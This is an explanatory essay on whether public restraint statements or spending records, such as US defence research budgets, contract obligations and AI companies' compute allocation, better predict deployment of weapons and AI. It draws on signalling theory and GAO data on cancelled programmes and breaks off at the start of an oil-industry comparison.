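# Gaps between declared restraint and research spending as a signal for AI commitments

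## What is being compared when words are set against spending?

Declared restraint is a public statement by a state or company that it will not develop, buy, deploy or use something, or will do so only within stated limits. A spending record consists of budgets, procurement notices and research contracts and, for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), how they divide their computing power. The two can appear to conflict. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for prototype AI in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". (The US Department of Defense has gone by both names since September 2025.) A day later, an OpenAI official said the company's policies forbid using its models to develop or use weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win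 from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

Do statements or spending better predict what happens later? This matters in practice because many promises about AI are voluntary commitments, which no law requires a company or state to make or keep, and because outsiders can sometimes trace spending. But a promise and a budget line often concern different things, so both need close reading before anyone can say that they conflict.

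### Five stages from research to use

A technology passes through five stages. Research establishes whether it works. Development turns it into a design that a factory or software team can reproduce. Procurement is buying it, deployment is giving it to people who could use it, and the last stage is actual use. Some programmes stop at each stage, so evidence about one stage is not evidence about the next.

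The step from deployment to use causes the most confusion. The United States has kept nuclear weapons in service since the 1940s but has used them in war only in August 1945. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), a summary of its budget request for fiscal year 2027, puts the nuclear request at $71.4 billion, including new submarines and bombers. A reader can predict from that figure, with some confidence, that the United States will have nuclear forces in service in the 2030s. But the figure is almost no help in predicting whether a president will order a launch, since the declared purpose of the forces is to deter.

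Money for use also tends to appear in budgets late. US forces carried out operations against Iran in 2026, and in June the White House budget office asked Congress for extra funds to cover the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Newspapers would have reported the fighting before any budget line named the conflict.

The comparison is harder still for AI companies because other people use the models they deploy. A company's rule against military use is a promise about its customers' conduct, and its accounts show at most what it sold and to whom.

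### Reading a defence budget

The US defence budget is a useful model because the Pentagon publishes so much of it. Of the $1.45 trillion it requested for 2027, about 30 per cent would go to operation and maintenance, 28 per cent to procurement, 24 per cent to research and development and 14 per cent to military pay. Construction, housing and internal funds make up the rest.

The department sorts its research and development money by type of work, using codes 6.1 to 6.8. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reproduces the official definitions, and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the amounts for 2027, out of a total of $343.7 billion.

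| Code and activity | What the money pays for | 2027 request | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Knowledge with no particular product in mind | $2.1bn | 0.6% |
| 6.2 Applied research | Ways to meet a recognised need, short of designing a system | $6.1bn | 1.8% |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Components and demonstration models | $17.4bn | 5% |
| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Trials of prototypes in realistic conditions | $103.8bn | 30% |
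| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering before full-rate production | $48.3bn | 14% |
| 6.6 Management support | Test ranges, laboratories, studies | $13.6bn | 4% |
| 6.7 Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for full production | $132.8bn | 39% |
| 6.8 Software pilot programmes | Developing, buying and running software | $2.0bn | 0.6% |

A separate fund for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, accounts for the remaining 5 per cent.

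More than half of what a newspaper calls "weapons research" therefore goes to systems that are close to production or past it. Codes 6.1 to 6.3, which the department calls science and technology, receive about 7.5 per cent of the total. Peltier (2020), in *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, had already found this imbalance in the 2021 request, with basic research at 2 per cent, applied research at 5 per cent and operational systems at 38 per cent.

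Funding under later codes is better evidence that the military will buy a system, but it gives less warning. Under the department's own regulation, projects under 6.3 "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases", although they should aim to reach them. The Army's 6.3 line for countering small drones rises from $7.8 million in 2026 to $156.5 million in the 2027 request, which is good evidence that the Army wants demonstrations but weak evidence that it will buy any particular device. Money under 6.5 is stronger evidence of a purchase because it funds work on a requirement that the military has already validated. By 6.7 the system is in service or approved for full production, so there is little left to predict.

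Software fits this scheme badly. The White House budget office describes code 6.8 as covering development, testing, procurement, operation and maintenance, so a single line can span four of the five stages. Because AI is largely software, its progress from one stage to the next may not be visible in the accounts.

Deployment is hard to find in the budget, even for ordinary weapons, because no line is labeled "deployed". The procurement lines show what the department buys and often how many. But the costs of housing, maintaining and crewing a system are in the construction, operations and pay accounts, and the Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its weapon-by-weapon figures for 2027.

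All of these sums are also requests. Peltier notes that the budget request is commonly described as "aspirational", and the word fits the 2027 version better than most because $350 billion of it is one-off money that depends on a separate bill under a special procedure called reconciliation. That money makes up more than half of the 6.4 line in the table. Congress has frozen spending levels through 11 December 2026 under a stopgap law (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). A Senate draft, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises, would move nearly $69 billion of the one-off request into regular funding.

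Legislators add items to a budget as well as cutting them. The department proposed to reduce or end funding for the E-7A, a radar aircraft, but House appropriators added money to buy it. If that money survives, the final budget will contain a line that reflects Congress's intentions and contradicts the department's.

### What contract notices add, and what stays hidden

A budget line shows what a department hopes to do, while a contract notice identifies who will do the work, where, and with which kind of money. Under the Pentagon's contracting rule, *205.303 Announcement of contract awards*, officials must report awards with a face value above $9 million and state the type of appropriation and its fiscal year. The type of appropriation helps to show what stage the work has reached. In the notices of 16 June 2025, the Navy's order for one more support vessel from a Louisiana shipyard was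 procurement, and the Navy committed its full value of $28.3 million from shipbuilding money. The OpenAI agreement drew on research money, and the notice describes prototypes.

A contract's face value is a poor guide to what the government will pay. The sum obligated, meaning legally committed, is a better one. For OpenAI the department obligated $1,999,998, or 1 per cent of the $200 million headline value. The same day, the Air Force announced a contract for training-aircraft electronics with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and obligated $8.8 million. Breaking Defense contrasted the OpenAI agreement, due for completion within about a year, with larger technology contracts that stretch over many years and guarantee only a fraction of their advertised value. Nine months later, at the end of March 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, still showed about $2.0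 million obligated, and the end date had slipped to June 2027. The record shows that the $200 million should not be read as money spent, but it does not settle how much business the two did together, because more money may have flowed under other agreement numbers.

The rule also has a gap. When a contract lets the military place orders over time, officials announce the estimated value at the start and need not report the orders until they exceed that estimate. The public may therefore hear about a large estimate but not about the purchases that follow.

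Both parties to a contract can describe it selectively. The department's notice puts warfighting first. OpenAI, announcing the same contract, called the $200 million a ceiling and wrote about transforming the department's administrative operations.

Secrecy also complicates the comparison. Classified programmes take up $58.7 billion of the 2027 research request, about a sixth. The Army's tables list secret lines under applied research, technology development and prototypes, so a reader can see the stage of the work but not what is being developed. Elsewhere even the stage is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts all classified research under category 6.7 in its breakdown, along with routine upgrades. The Air Force department's budget also includes $52.3 billion, or 13.4 per cent, that passes through to other agencies, according to Air & Space Forces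 Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*.

Even public budget lines can hide things when they are broad. Congress let the Army merge 13 lines for drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare in the 2026 budget so that managers could shift money more freely, according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026). As a result, an outsider can no longer tell from the total which of the three is growing. The 2025 reconciliation law was even less specific. It funded broad purposes as well as named weapons, and Congress attached no statement tying the sums to budget lines. At the extreme, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* notes that the $53.6 billion request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group came without full details of the planned spending.

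Budget line titles can also mislead. Three Army research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their names held a total of about $68 million in 2026. All three are empty in the 2027 request. The department as a whole is asking for tens of billions for AI that year, so the Army has probably moved the work under other headings rather than given up on it, though the table lists no reason.

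Searching the descriptions beneath the titles helps, but the result depends on the method. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, searched the 2020 budget books for AI terms at three levels of detail. They classed 13 of 143 programme elements (the largest units) as AI-related, but 287 of 2,312 components (the smallest). Counting whole programme elements includes unrelated work and misses AI projects filed elsewhere. Counting components leaves out projects for which the books give no breakdown. Programme managers may also use fashionable terms to describe work that has little to do with AI. Peltier's text-sorting model classified $1.98 billion of the 2021 request as AI, while the department's own figure was $841 million. Anyone comparing a promise with "AI spending" therefore needs to specify whose count they are using.

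### Compute as a company's budget

AI companies don't publish comparable tables. Their total spending is weak evidence of their intentions, because the same chips can train a more capable model, run safety experiments or answer customers' questions. Measuring the compute, or computing power, that each activity receives distinguishes between these uses. Engineers often count compute in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

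Compute serves as the measure of spending because it is scarce and nearly all AI work needs it. A talented team cannot train a leading model without chips, and chip time given to one group is unavailable to the others. Managers' decisions about who gets it therefore show priorities that a payroll would not. OpenAI used compute as the unit for the same reason in 2023, when it promised safety research a fifth of the compute it had secured by then.

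The stages have rough counterparts in AI. Small experimental runs resemble research, and a large training run resembles development. Chips reserved for serving a finished model point to deployment, and customers' queries correspond to use. The comparison breaks down, however, on how long allocations last. Congress ties money to a purpose by law, and moving it takes paperwork that somebody may notice, whereas a company can switch chips from safety tests to training overnight. A single measurement of a company's compute use therefore describes one moment, while an annual appropriation binds a department for at least a year.

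Governments now budget for compute too. The largest AI item in the Pentagon's 2027 request is $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal", mostly for infrastructure. This is an especially clear case of dual-use spending, because a data centre can be used for either permitted or restricted applications.

### Kinds of restraint statement

Spending contradicts a statement only if it pays for what the speaker ruled out, at the stage and in the period the statement covers. Many apparent gaps fail this test. For example, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Building more of them may alarm its neighbours, but it doesn't break that promise.

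A ban rules something out altogether, but its scope depends on its wording. OpenAI's policy, as one of its officials described it in 2025, was a ban on developing weapons. Warfighting also includes planning, supply and intelligence, so an agreement to build warfighting prototypes would not necessarily breach that ban. That would depend on what OpenAI built, and the notice is too vague to tell.

A condition allows the activity within limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a ban on deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of US persons, even with personal data bought on the open market. A large surveillance contract would be consistent with that wording if the targets were foreigners, and the word "deliberate" makes it arguable whether the ban covers data collected by accident. A spending total could not reveal a breach, because an inspector would need to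 know whom the system was used to monitor.

"No current plans" is weaker than either, because it describes only what the speaker intends at the time. It is consistent with spending on research and even prototypes, since governments fund such work partly to find out whether a plan would be worth having. Paying to keep an option open without having decided to take it is hedging. Outsiders can still learn from the spending, but not from the statement, that the speaker could change course sooner than a rival that had funded no such work.

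A call for others to stop may contain no promise. A company that urges the whole industry to pause, or offers to pause if its competitors do, can keep buying chips in the meantime without breaking its word. Critics may fairly doubt its sincerity, but to show that it broke a commitment, they would need a statement in which the company bound itself and the date that commitment took effect.

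## Why might spending reveal intentions better than statements, and when would it not?

Even when a promise and a budget line concern the same activity at the same stage, an outsider has to decide which to believe. Economists and political scientists study this problem as signalling, in which a sender knows something about itself that a receiver wants to know, and may gain by misleading the receiver. Signalling theory supports the common belief that spending is more reliable evidence of intentions than statements are, but only under certain conditions, which weapons programmes and AI companies do not always meet.

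### What free statements can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. It can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the message is more informative when the two sides want similar things.

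The equations in *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) teaching notes on the model, can be applied to invented numbers. Suppose that the danger from a weapons programme is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that only the government running it knows the value. The government wants its rival to react as if the danger were 0.1 lower than it is. An exact report would not be credible, because the government would always understate the danger slightly. Two messages remain believable, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The rival treats them as 0.35 and 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A government whose true value is 0.7 would like the rival to act on 0.6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The reassuring message is vague because it covers 70 per cent of all cases. If the government wanted its rival to underestimate the danger by 0.25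 or more, no message would be believable.

Declared restraint is often a weak signal because a state may want its rivals to relax whether or not it plans to deploy. Wolitzky notes that when the sender wants the same reaction regardless of the truth, and the receiver has only two options, messages that carry no expense or penalty for the sender convey nothing.

Freelance work platforms show how statements can become uninformative when people can make them freely. Workers could state how many hours a week they had free, and at first those who claimed many hours received more invitations and signed more contracts. Eventually 88.6 per cent of workers claimed 30 hours or more however busy they were, according to a research summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Those who claimed to be fully available then accepted invitations barely more often than the rest.

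### Why cost alone is not enough

A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because someone with other intentions would find it too costly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic model. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can see only their schooling. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting both effort and money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else.

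- Less productive workers skip school if 2 − *y* is less than 1.
- More productive workers attend if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1.

Both conditions hold when *y* is between 1 and 2, and schooling then sorts the workers perfectly even though it teaches them nothing useful. The difference in cost between the two groups matters more than the size of the cost, because if schooling cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

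*Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which recipients trusted promises more often when they had taken more effort to send, even though the senders were not significantly more trustworthy. An observer could make the same mistake by treating a large budget as evidence of intent.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to states and distinguished two kinds of cost. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that an audience at home will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war at the outset. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that tying hands is attractive because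 an honest leader never incurs the penalty for breaking a promise, whereas honest and dishonest leaders alike bear a sunk cost. Signalling theory therefore does not rank spending above statements in general, since a promise backed by a real penalty can be as convincing as spending and cost an honest sender less.

Military mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects and found that combining them makes bluffing possible again.

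In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) extended Fearon's two mechanisms to four by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. In 2023 Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's examples in AI |
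|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification, tools that account for chips in data centres |
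| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, following through recovers some of the cost | More interpretable models, work on standards |

In Quek's experiments all four made a sender more credible when the costs were high. Only reducible costs did so when they were low.

CSET's brief also looks at companies that release language models, and a more expensive example has appeared since. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, giving access to selected partners instead. A company indifferent to the danger would have less reason to accept the lost sales. But Anthropic had already built the model, so the decision was evidence about its approach to deployment, not about any restraint in development. The signal may also weaken as it becomes common,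 because caution is then harder to tell from industry habit. According to CSET's summary, TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) reported that leading companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models.

### The case for following the money

Weapons development comes close to a reducible cost, because a state that deploys the weapon gets the use of what it paid for, while a state that never deploys it gets little except knowledge. The same bill is therefore effectively larger for the state that will refrain, which is the difference that Spence's model requires. That difference grows at later stages, because a government that never deploys the weapon loses much more on a production line than on a few laboratory grants.

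Money is also scarce. A minister can sign any number of statements, but funding one programme means refusing another, so a funded programme is evidence that somebody with authority preferred it to the alternatives. This argument is weak for small sums, because a few million dollars displaces almost nothing in a budget of hundreds of billions.

Most spending also serves the spender's own purposes. Engineers need a test range whether or not foreigners are watching. Spence observed that people who invest in education may not think of it as signalling, and CSET notes that some signals are unintentional. Spending that isn't meant as a signal is useful evidence because nobody designed it to mislead. It may lose that advantage once outsiders start using it as a test. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how hard it is to send a signal without taking the action behind it,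 and how perverse incentives change the signal's meaning. If customers or regulators began to reward large safety budgets, a company could reclassify ordinary engineering as safety work.

Spending can also cause the deployment it appears to predict. A development programme hires specialists whose careers depend on it and gives suppliers a reason to lobby for the next contract. Legislators may defend the programme to protect jobs in their districts, even after the military has lost interest. The House added money for the E-7A radar aircraft against the Pentagon's wishes, which shows that a programme can continue despite its sponsor's doubts, whatever the legislators' motives were. In such a case, the early budget would have been a good predictor of deployment even if nobody had intended to deploy when the spending began.

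### Where spending misleads

Hedging is the most ordinary source of error. Suppose a government sees a one in ten chance that it will want a weapon within a decade, and early research would save it five years if it did. Paying for the research may be sensible. If the estimate is right, nine in ten governments in that position will fund the research and never deploy the weapon. An observer who treated the research as a plan to deploy would be wrong about all of those nine. Hedging is a less plausible explanation as spending grows, though a rich state can afford to hedge with prototypes.

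Dual-use spending is hard to interpret even when none of it is secret, because researchers who design a protective mask or a vaccine have to understand the agent it protects against. Spending that looks reassuring can be ambiguous too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that money spent on making AI models follow a written specification of how they should behave may be weak evidence of restraint on its own, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway. Such spending is informative only to the extent that it exceeds what a company's commercial interest would justify.

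A state that fears a rival's programme can have the same budget as one with an aggressive plan. Yoder describes how hard it is to tell which goal lies behind an act. China's push for control in the South China Sea, for example, could serve national identity, natural resources, military advantage or control of trade routes, and the United States cares about these to very different degrees. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how uncertainty about an adversary's preferences, combined with an imperfect view of its actions, can lead to conflict spirals. Two states that would both rather not deploy may each fund a programme in response to the other and end up deploying. An observer who took their budgets as a sign of intent would have predicted the deployment correctly but been wrong about what either state wanted.

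Secrecy causes the most trouble when outsiders treat a lack of visible spending as evidence of restraint. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the study of communication, one where people can lie freely and one where they can withhold information but cannot lie. Published budgets are closer to the second, because auditors and legislators make it hard to invent figures but officials can classify a programme. In the United States, the most sensitive weapons work goes into Special Access Programs. Patell and Guest point out that the defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting for some of these and inform only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. The absence of a budget line for a weapon may therefore show only that the programme is well hidden.

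### Why a well-meaning state may keep spending

A peaceful state often won't cut spending to prove its good faith, even if others treat that spending as evidence of bad intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, explains that the actions that would demonstrate the state's motives also leave it more vulnerable to attack. Yoder adds that the danger may come from a third country. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others, even if it never wanted to attack anyone.

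Montgomery argues that a state usually can't reveal its motives safely by switching to purely defensive weapons. When defence is more effective than attack, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them reveals little and only a large concession would convince anyone. When attack is more effective, giving up offensive weapons is dangerous. A state can reveal its motives safely only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Similarly, Yoder notes that arms control agreements are convincing only if they favour the other side, because an aggressive state would also sign an agreement that improved its own position.

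Continued spending is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, especially for a state with several rivals. When peaceful states avoid risky cuts, they also make it easier for aggressive states to pass as peaceful, since those states need only copy small gestures that any state can make.

An AI company may sincerely call for an industry-wide pause and still keep buying chips because it expects to lose customers, staff and influence if it alone stops. Its purchases don't show what it would do under an agreement that also bound its competitors.

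### How a promise can bind

A public promise can reveal intentions when someone can punish the speaker for breaking it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Voters may remove a leader who looks incompetent, and other governments may stop trusting the country's promises. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) examines the damage to a state's international reputation when it breaks a commitment to peace. Patell and Guest cite it as experimental evidence that such costs can make assurances credible.

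Promises of restraint are nonetheless less binding than threats. Yoder reviews experiments in which the domestic penalty for breaking an assurance was either weaker than the penalty for an empty threat or absent. Voters who dislike the rival may welcome the broken promise. Allies can punish a state only if they disapprove and have other partners to turn to. Promises also weaken over time because, as Fearon acknowledged, a leader's successor may feel little obligation to keep them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) points out that such a penalty, or audience cost, cannot work as a signal if people in the target country do not recognise it.

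For a company, the relevant audiences are customers, employees, investors and regulators. A promise that staff cite when they accept a job, or that appears in a contract, is harder to drop than a line in a speech. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may weigh the consequences of breaking a promise differently from governments.

### Could the United States promise restraint with powerful AI?

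In a February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest apply this theory to an extreme case. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming power. The promise would restrict only how the United States used its AI systems, so it could still build and own them.

The model has two players, the United States and a rival. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a war before the balance of power shifts. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

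Sunk costs don't reveal a government's intentions in this model. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding the early war than a restrained one does, because it expects to dominate afterwards, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would. A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, both kinds of government keep their word. The rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know. However, the penalty may be too small, because the gain could be enormous and a country that dominates the world may have little to fear from anyone's disapproval.

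A restrained government may also change its mind. The rival should wait only if the chance that the government turns aggressive is no greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is what the rival would lose in an early war and *V* is what it would lose if the United States exploited its advantage. If *c* is 10 and *V* is 100, both invented values, the rival would tolerate a chance of at most 10 per cent. Elections alone could lead the rival to think the risk is higher than that.

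Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult when rivals are confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and would want to use it, though major policy effort together with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. They consider restraint more feasible under realistic uncertainty, because the United States would then only need to reduce its rivals' fear below the point at which they would attack. Among the costly signals, they see promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

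Their argument about shifting power also implies a limit on what a spending record can show. A budget reflects the choices of today's leaders under today's constraints, and both may change before the technology is ready.

### A worked example

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to estimate how far a budget line should change an outsider's mind, given the relevant numbers. In this example, where all the figures are invented, there are 2,000 weapons programmes, and half will end in deployment. Governments issue a restraint statement for 90 per cent of the programmes that will stop short of deployment and 70 per cent of those that will end in it. An outsider can find a development-stage budget line for 20 per cent of the programmes that will stop short and 80 per cent of those that will end in deployment, and a basic-research line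 for 60 per cent and 85 per cent respectively.

| What the outsider finds | Programmes that stop short | Programmes that end in deployment | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Restraint statement | 900 | 700 | 44% |
| Statement and development line | 180 | 560 | 76% |
| Statement, no development line | 720 | 140 | 16% |
| Statement and basic-research line | 540 | 595 | 52% |
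| Statement, no basic-research line | 360 | 105 | 23% |

A statement of restraint lowers the chance of deployment only slightly, because most governments that will deploy also make one. A budget line for development raises the chance a lot, because it is four times as common among governments that will deploy as among those that won't. Funding for basic research barely changes the chance, since many governments that will never deploy also provide it, but the absence of such funding is more informative.

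If future deployers hid half of their development lines, finding a line would raise the chance to only 61 per cent, and finding none would leave it at 37 per cent instead of 16.

The calculation also assumes that the statement and the budget line are independent given the eventual outcome, so that among future deployers, those that promise restraint are as likely to have a visible budget line as those that stay silent. This may be false, because a government that has promised restraint has an extra reason to hide the programme, and another may promise restraint because journalists found the budget line. Counting the same money twice is a related error. If the outsider treated a contract notice for the same programme as a separate finding of equal strength, the chance would appear to rise from 76 to 93 per cent, although the notice might add almost nothing.

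The base rate of deployment matters as much as the evidence. If only one programme in ten ended in deployment, a programme with both a restraint statement and a development budget line would have a 26 per cent chance of deployment, so an outsider who predicted deployment would usually be wrong.

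## Has anyone measured whether money predicts behaviour better than promises?

The rates in the worked example above were invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers would have to follow many weapons programmes or AI projects, record what the sponsors promised and spent, and count how often the promises and the spending each gave the right forecast. None of the studies described below does this for weapons or AI. Auditors have counted how often funded US weapons fail to reach the troops, which is part of the data such a test needs. Other researchers have compared words with money in the oil industry and in American party politics, and the two comparisons give very different impressions of how reliable words are.

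### What a fair test needs

Researchers would have to select programmes as of a date when their outcomes were still unknown. They might take every weapon that entered full development in a given year, including those that never entered service, because a list of successes would leave out the cases where spending predicted wrongly. One group of coders would then record the public statements about each programme and another group its funding. Neither group would see the other's work or know the outcome, because a coder who knew that a weapon had entered service could easily read an ambiguous statement as a lie.

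The test also needs a fixed date for checking whether the weapon is in service, and for weapons that date has to be far off. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 43 major programmes took an average of about 11 years from start to first usable capability. A study that stopped after five years would count most such programmes as "not deployed" and wrongly conclude that spending was a poor predictor of deployment.

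Only programmes where spending and promises predict different behaviour can show which is the better predictor. Suppose a list of 40 programmes contains ten such disagreements, and spending is right in seven of them. That would be weak evidence for spending, because ten coin tosses produce seven or more heads about 17 per cent of the time. If spending were right in 28 out of 40 such disagreements, the probability of a result at least that good by chance would be below 1 per cent. If one programme in four produced a disagreement, researchers would need a list of 160 programmes to find 40.

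Famous deceptions can't replace such a list. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme, and people remember the case because the promise was false. In the worked example, 76 per cent of the programmes with both a restraint statement and a development budget line ended in deployment, and any of these could have become a scandal. The rest, in which a government paid for development but did not deploy, would have attracted little notice. A historian who collected only the scandals would therefore find that spending predicted behaviour correctly every time.

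Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators often trace the money only after a defector talks or a government falls. A budget that looks conclusive today may have been unknown to forecasters at the time.

### How often funded weapons fail to arrive

In 2010 the Secretary of the U.S. Army commissioned an independent panel to review how the Army buys weapons. Its report, *Army Strong* (2011), counted 22 major programmes that the Army had cancelled since 1990, 15 of them from 2001 onwards.

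That count isn't a rate, because it leaves out the programmes that succeeded. The panel came closer to a rate by tracing 40 major programmes from the decision to start engineering development, which budget code 6.5 pays for, to the first small production run. The Army cancelled 23 per cent of them. Delays affected 68 per cent and typically lasted about two years. The cancellation figure is probably too low, because some programmes had entered this stage as late as 2006 and the Army still had time to cancel them. Even so, a more elaborate forecasting method would have to beat the simple prediction that all 40 would survive, which ignores every official statement and was right about 31 of them at the time of the count.

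The losses were larger when measured in money. Between 1995 and 2009 the Army spent $98.0 billion, in 2010 dollars, on development beyond the science and technology stages, and $32.3 billion of this went to programmes that it later cancelled. Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles, drones and missile launchers, accounted for $19.0 billion. According to the panel, cancelled programmes took about a quarter of each year's money even without it. The panel's table supports this for 1995 to 2002, but over the whole period the share without Future Combat Systems was only 13 per cent. One very large cancelled programme can therefore dominate any measure that weights programmes by cost.

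These programmes are false positives, cases in which spending suggested a deployment that did not follow. Restraint had little to do with the cancellations, which the panel blamed on over-optimistic budgets, immature technology, expanding requirements and cost overruns. It found that only a few programmes ended because the threat had changed. The Army had wanted these weapons and had said so, which means that in these cases its official statements of intent were as poor a guide to deployment as its budgets.

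More recent programmes have failed in similar ways. GAO's 2026 assessment covered 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes and described three that the Pentagon had ended or was about to end:

- the M-10 Booker, an Army combat vehicle, after more than seven years of development
- the Constellation-class frigate, after more than five years
- OCX, a ground-control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

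Three of the 104 programmes ended in roughly one year. If the same share ended every year, about 30 per cent would be gone after 12 years, which is about how long GAO expects a major programme to take. One year of data is too little to establish such a rate, and many of the 104 are already in service and unlikely to be cancelled. Outcomes can also be hard to classify. The Navy cut its frigate plan from 20 ships to two and is still reviewing those two, so researchers would have to decide in advance whether two ships count as deployment.

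Some equipment fails even after the military has bought it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The programme produced nearly 10,000 headsets, but they do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing. The Navy spent $1.84 billion starting to modernise four cruisers and then retired them before they could deploy.

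### From prototype to purchase

More programmes probably fail at earlier stages, but the records of those stages are poor. The Pentagon pays for many prototypes through "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts exempt from the usual procurement rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was one. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that in fiscal year 2024 the department committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements and $2 billion to production agreements.

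The department does not know how many of its prototypes it went on to buy, because a successful prototype can go into production under an ordinary contract, and it doesn't systematically track those contracts. Ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined planned to move to production this way. Production money in any year may also pay for the results of earlier prototypes, so the figures don't show that one prototype in eight leads to a purchase.

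According to GAO, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, made 450 prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023 and reported that 51 per cent of completed prototypes went into production. That rate excludes any prototype that a company abandoned, so the chance that an award would lead to production may have been lower.

GAO, Congress's auditor, has also tracked fast-track programmes since 2018. Four of them began as "rapid fielding" efforts, which are supposed to start production within six months, but only one has fully moved into production.

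| Start of the count | End of the count | Result | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed prototype of commercial technology | Production | 51% succeeded | GAO | Omits unfinished prototypes |
| Start of engineering development, Army | First production run | 23% cancelled | U.S. Army | Some programmes were still under way |
| Start of rapid fielding | Full production | 1 of 4 so far | GAO | Very small sample |

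The first two rows fit the expectation that the odds improve with each stage, from about one in two for a finished prototype to about three in four for a weapon entering engineering development. But one row covers commercial technology and the other covers tanks, missiles and helicopters, so the stage may not explain the whole difference. The third row shows that the official name of a stage can be misleading. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, even if their schedules assumed otherwise. None of these counts covers basic or applied research, where a single finding may contribute to several weapons or to none.

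### Oil companies' words and investments

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compares what the four companies said about clean energy with their strategies and investments over 12 years from 2009, measuring statements and investments separately. The four account for more than 10 per cent of global carbon emissions since 1965, according to *Are oil majors greenwashing?* (Anchondo, 2022).

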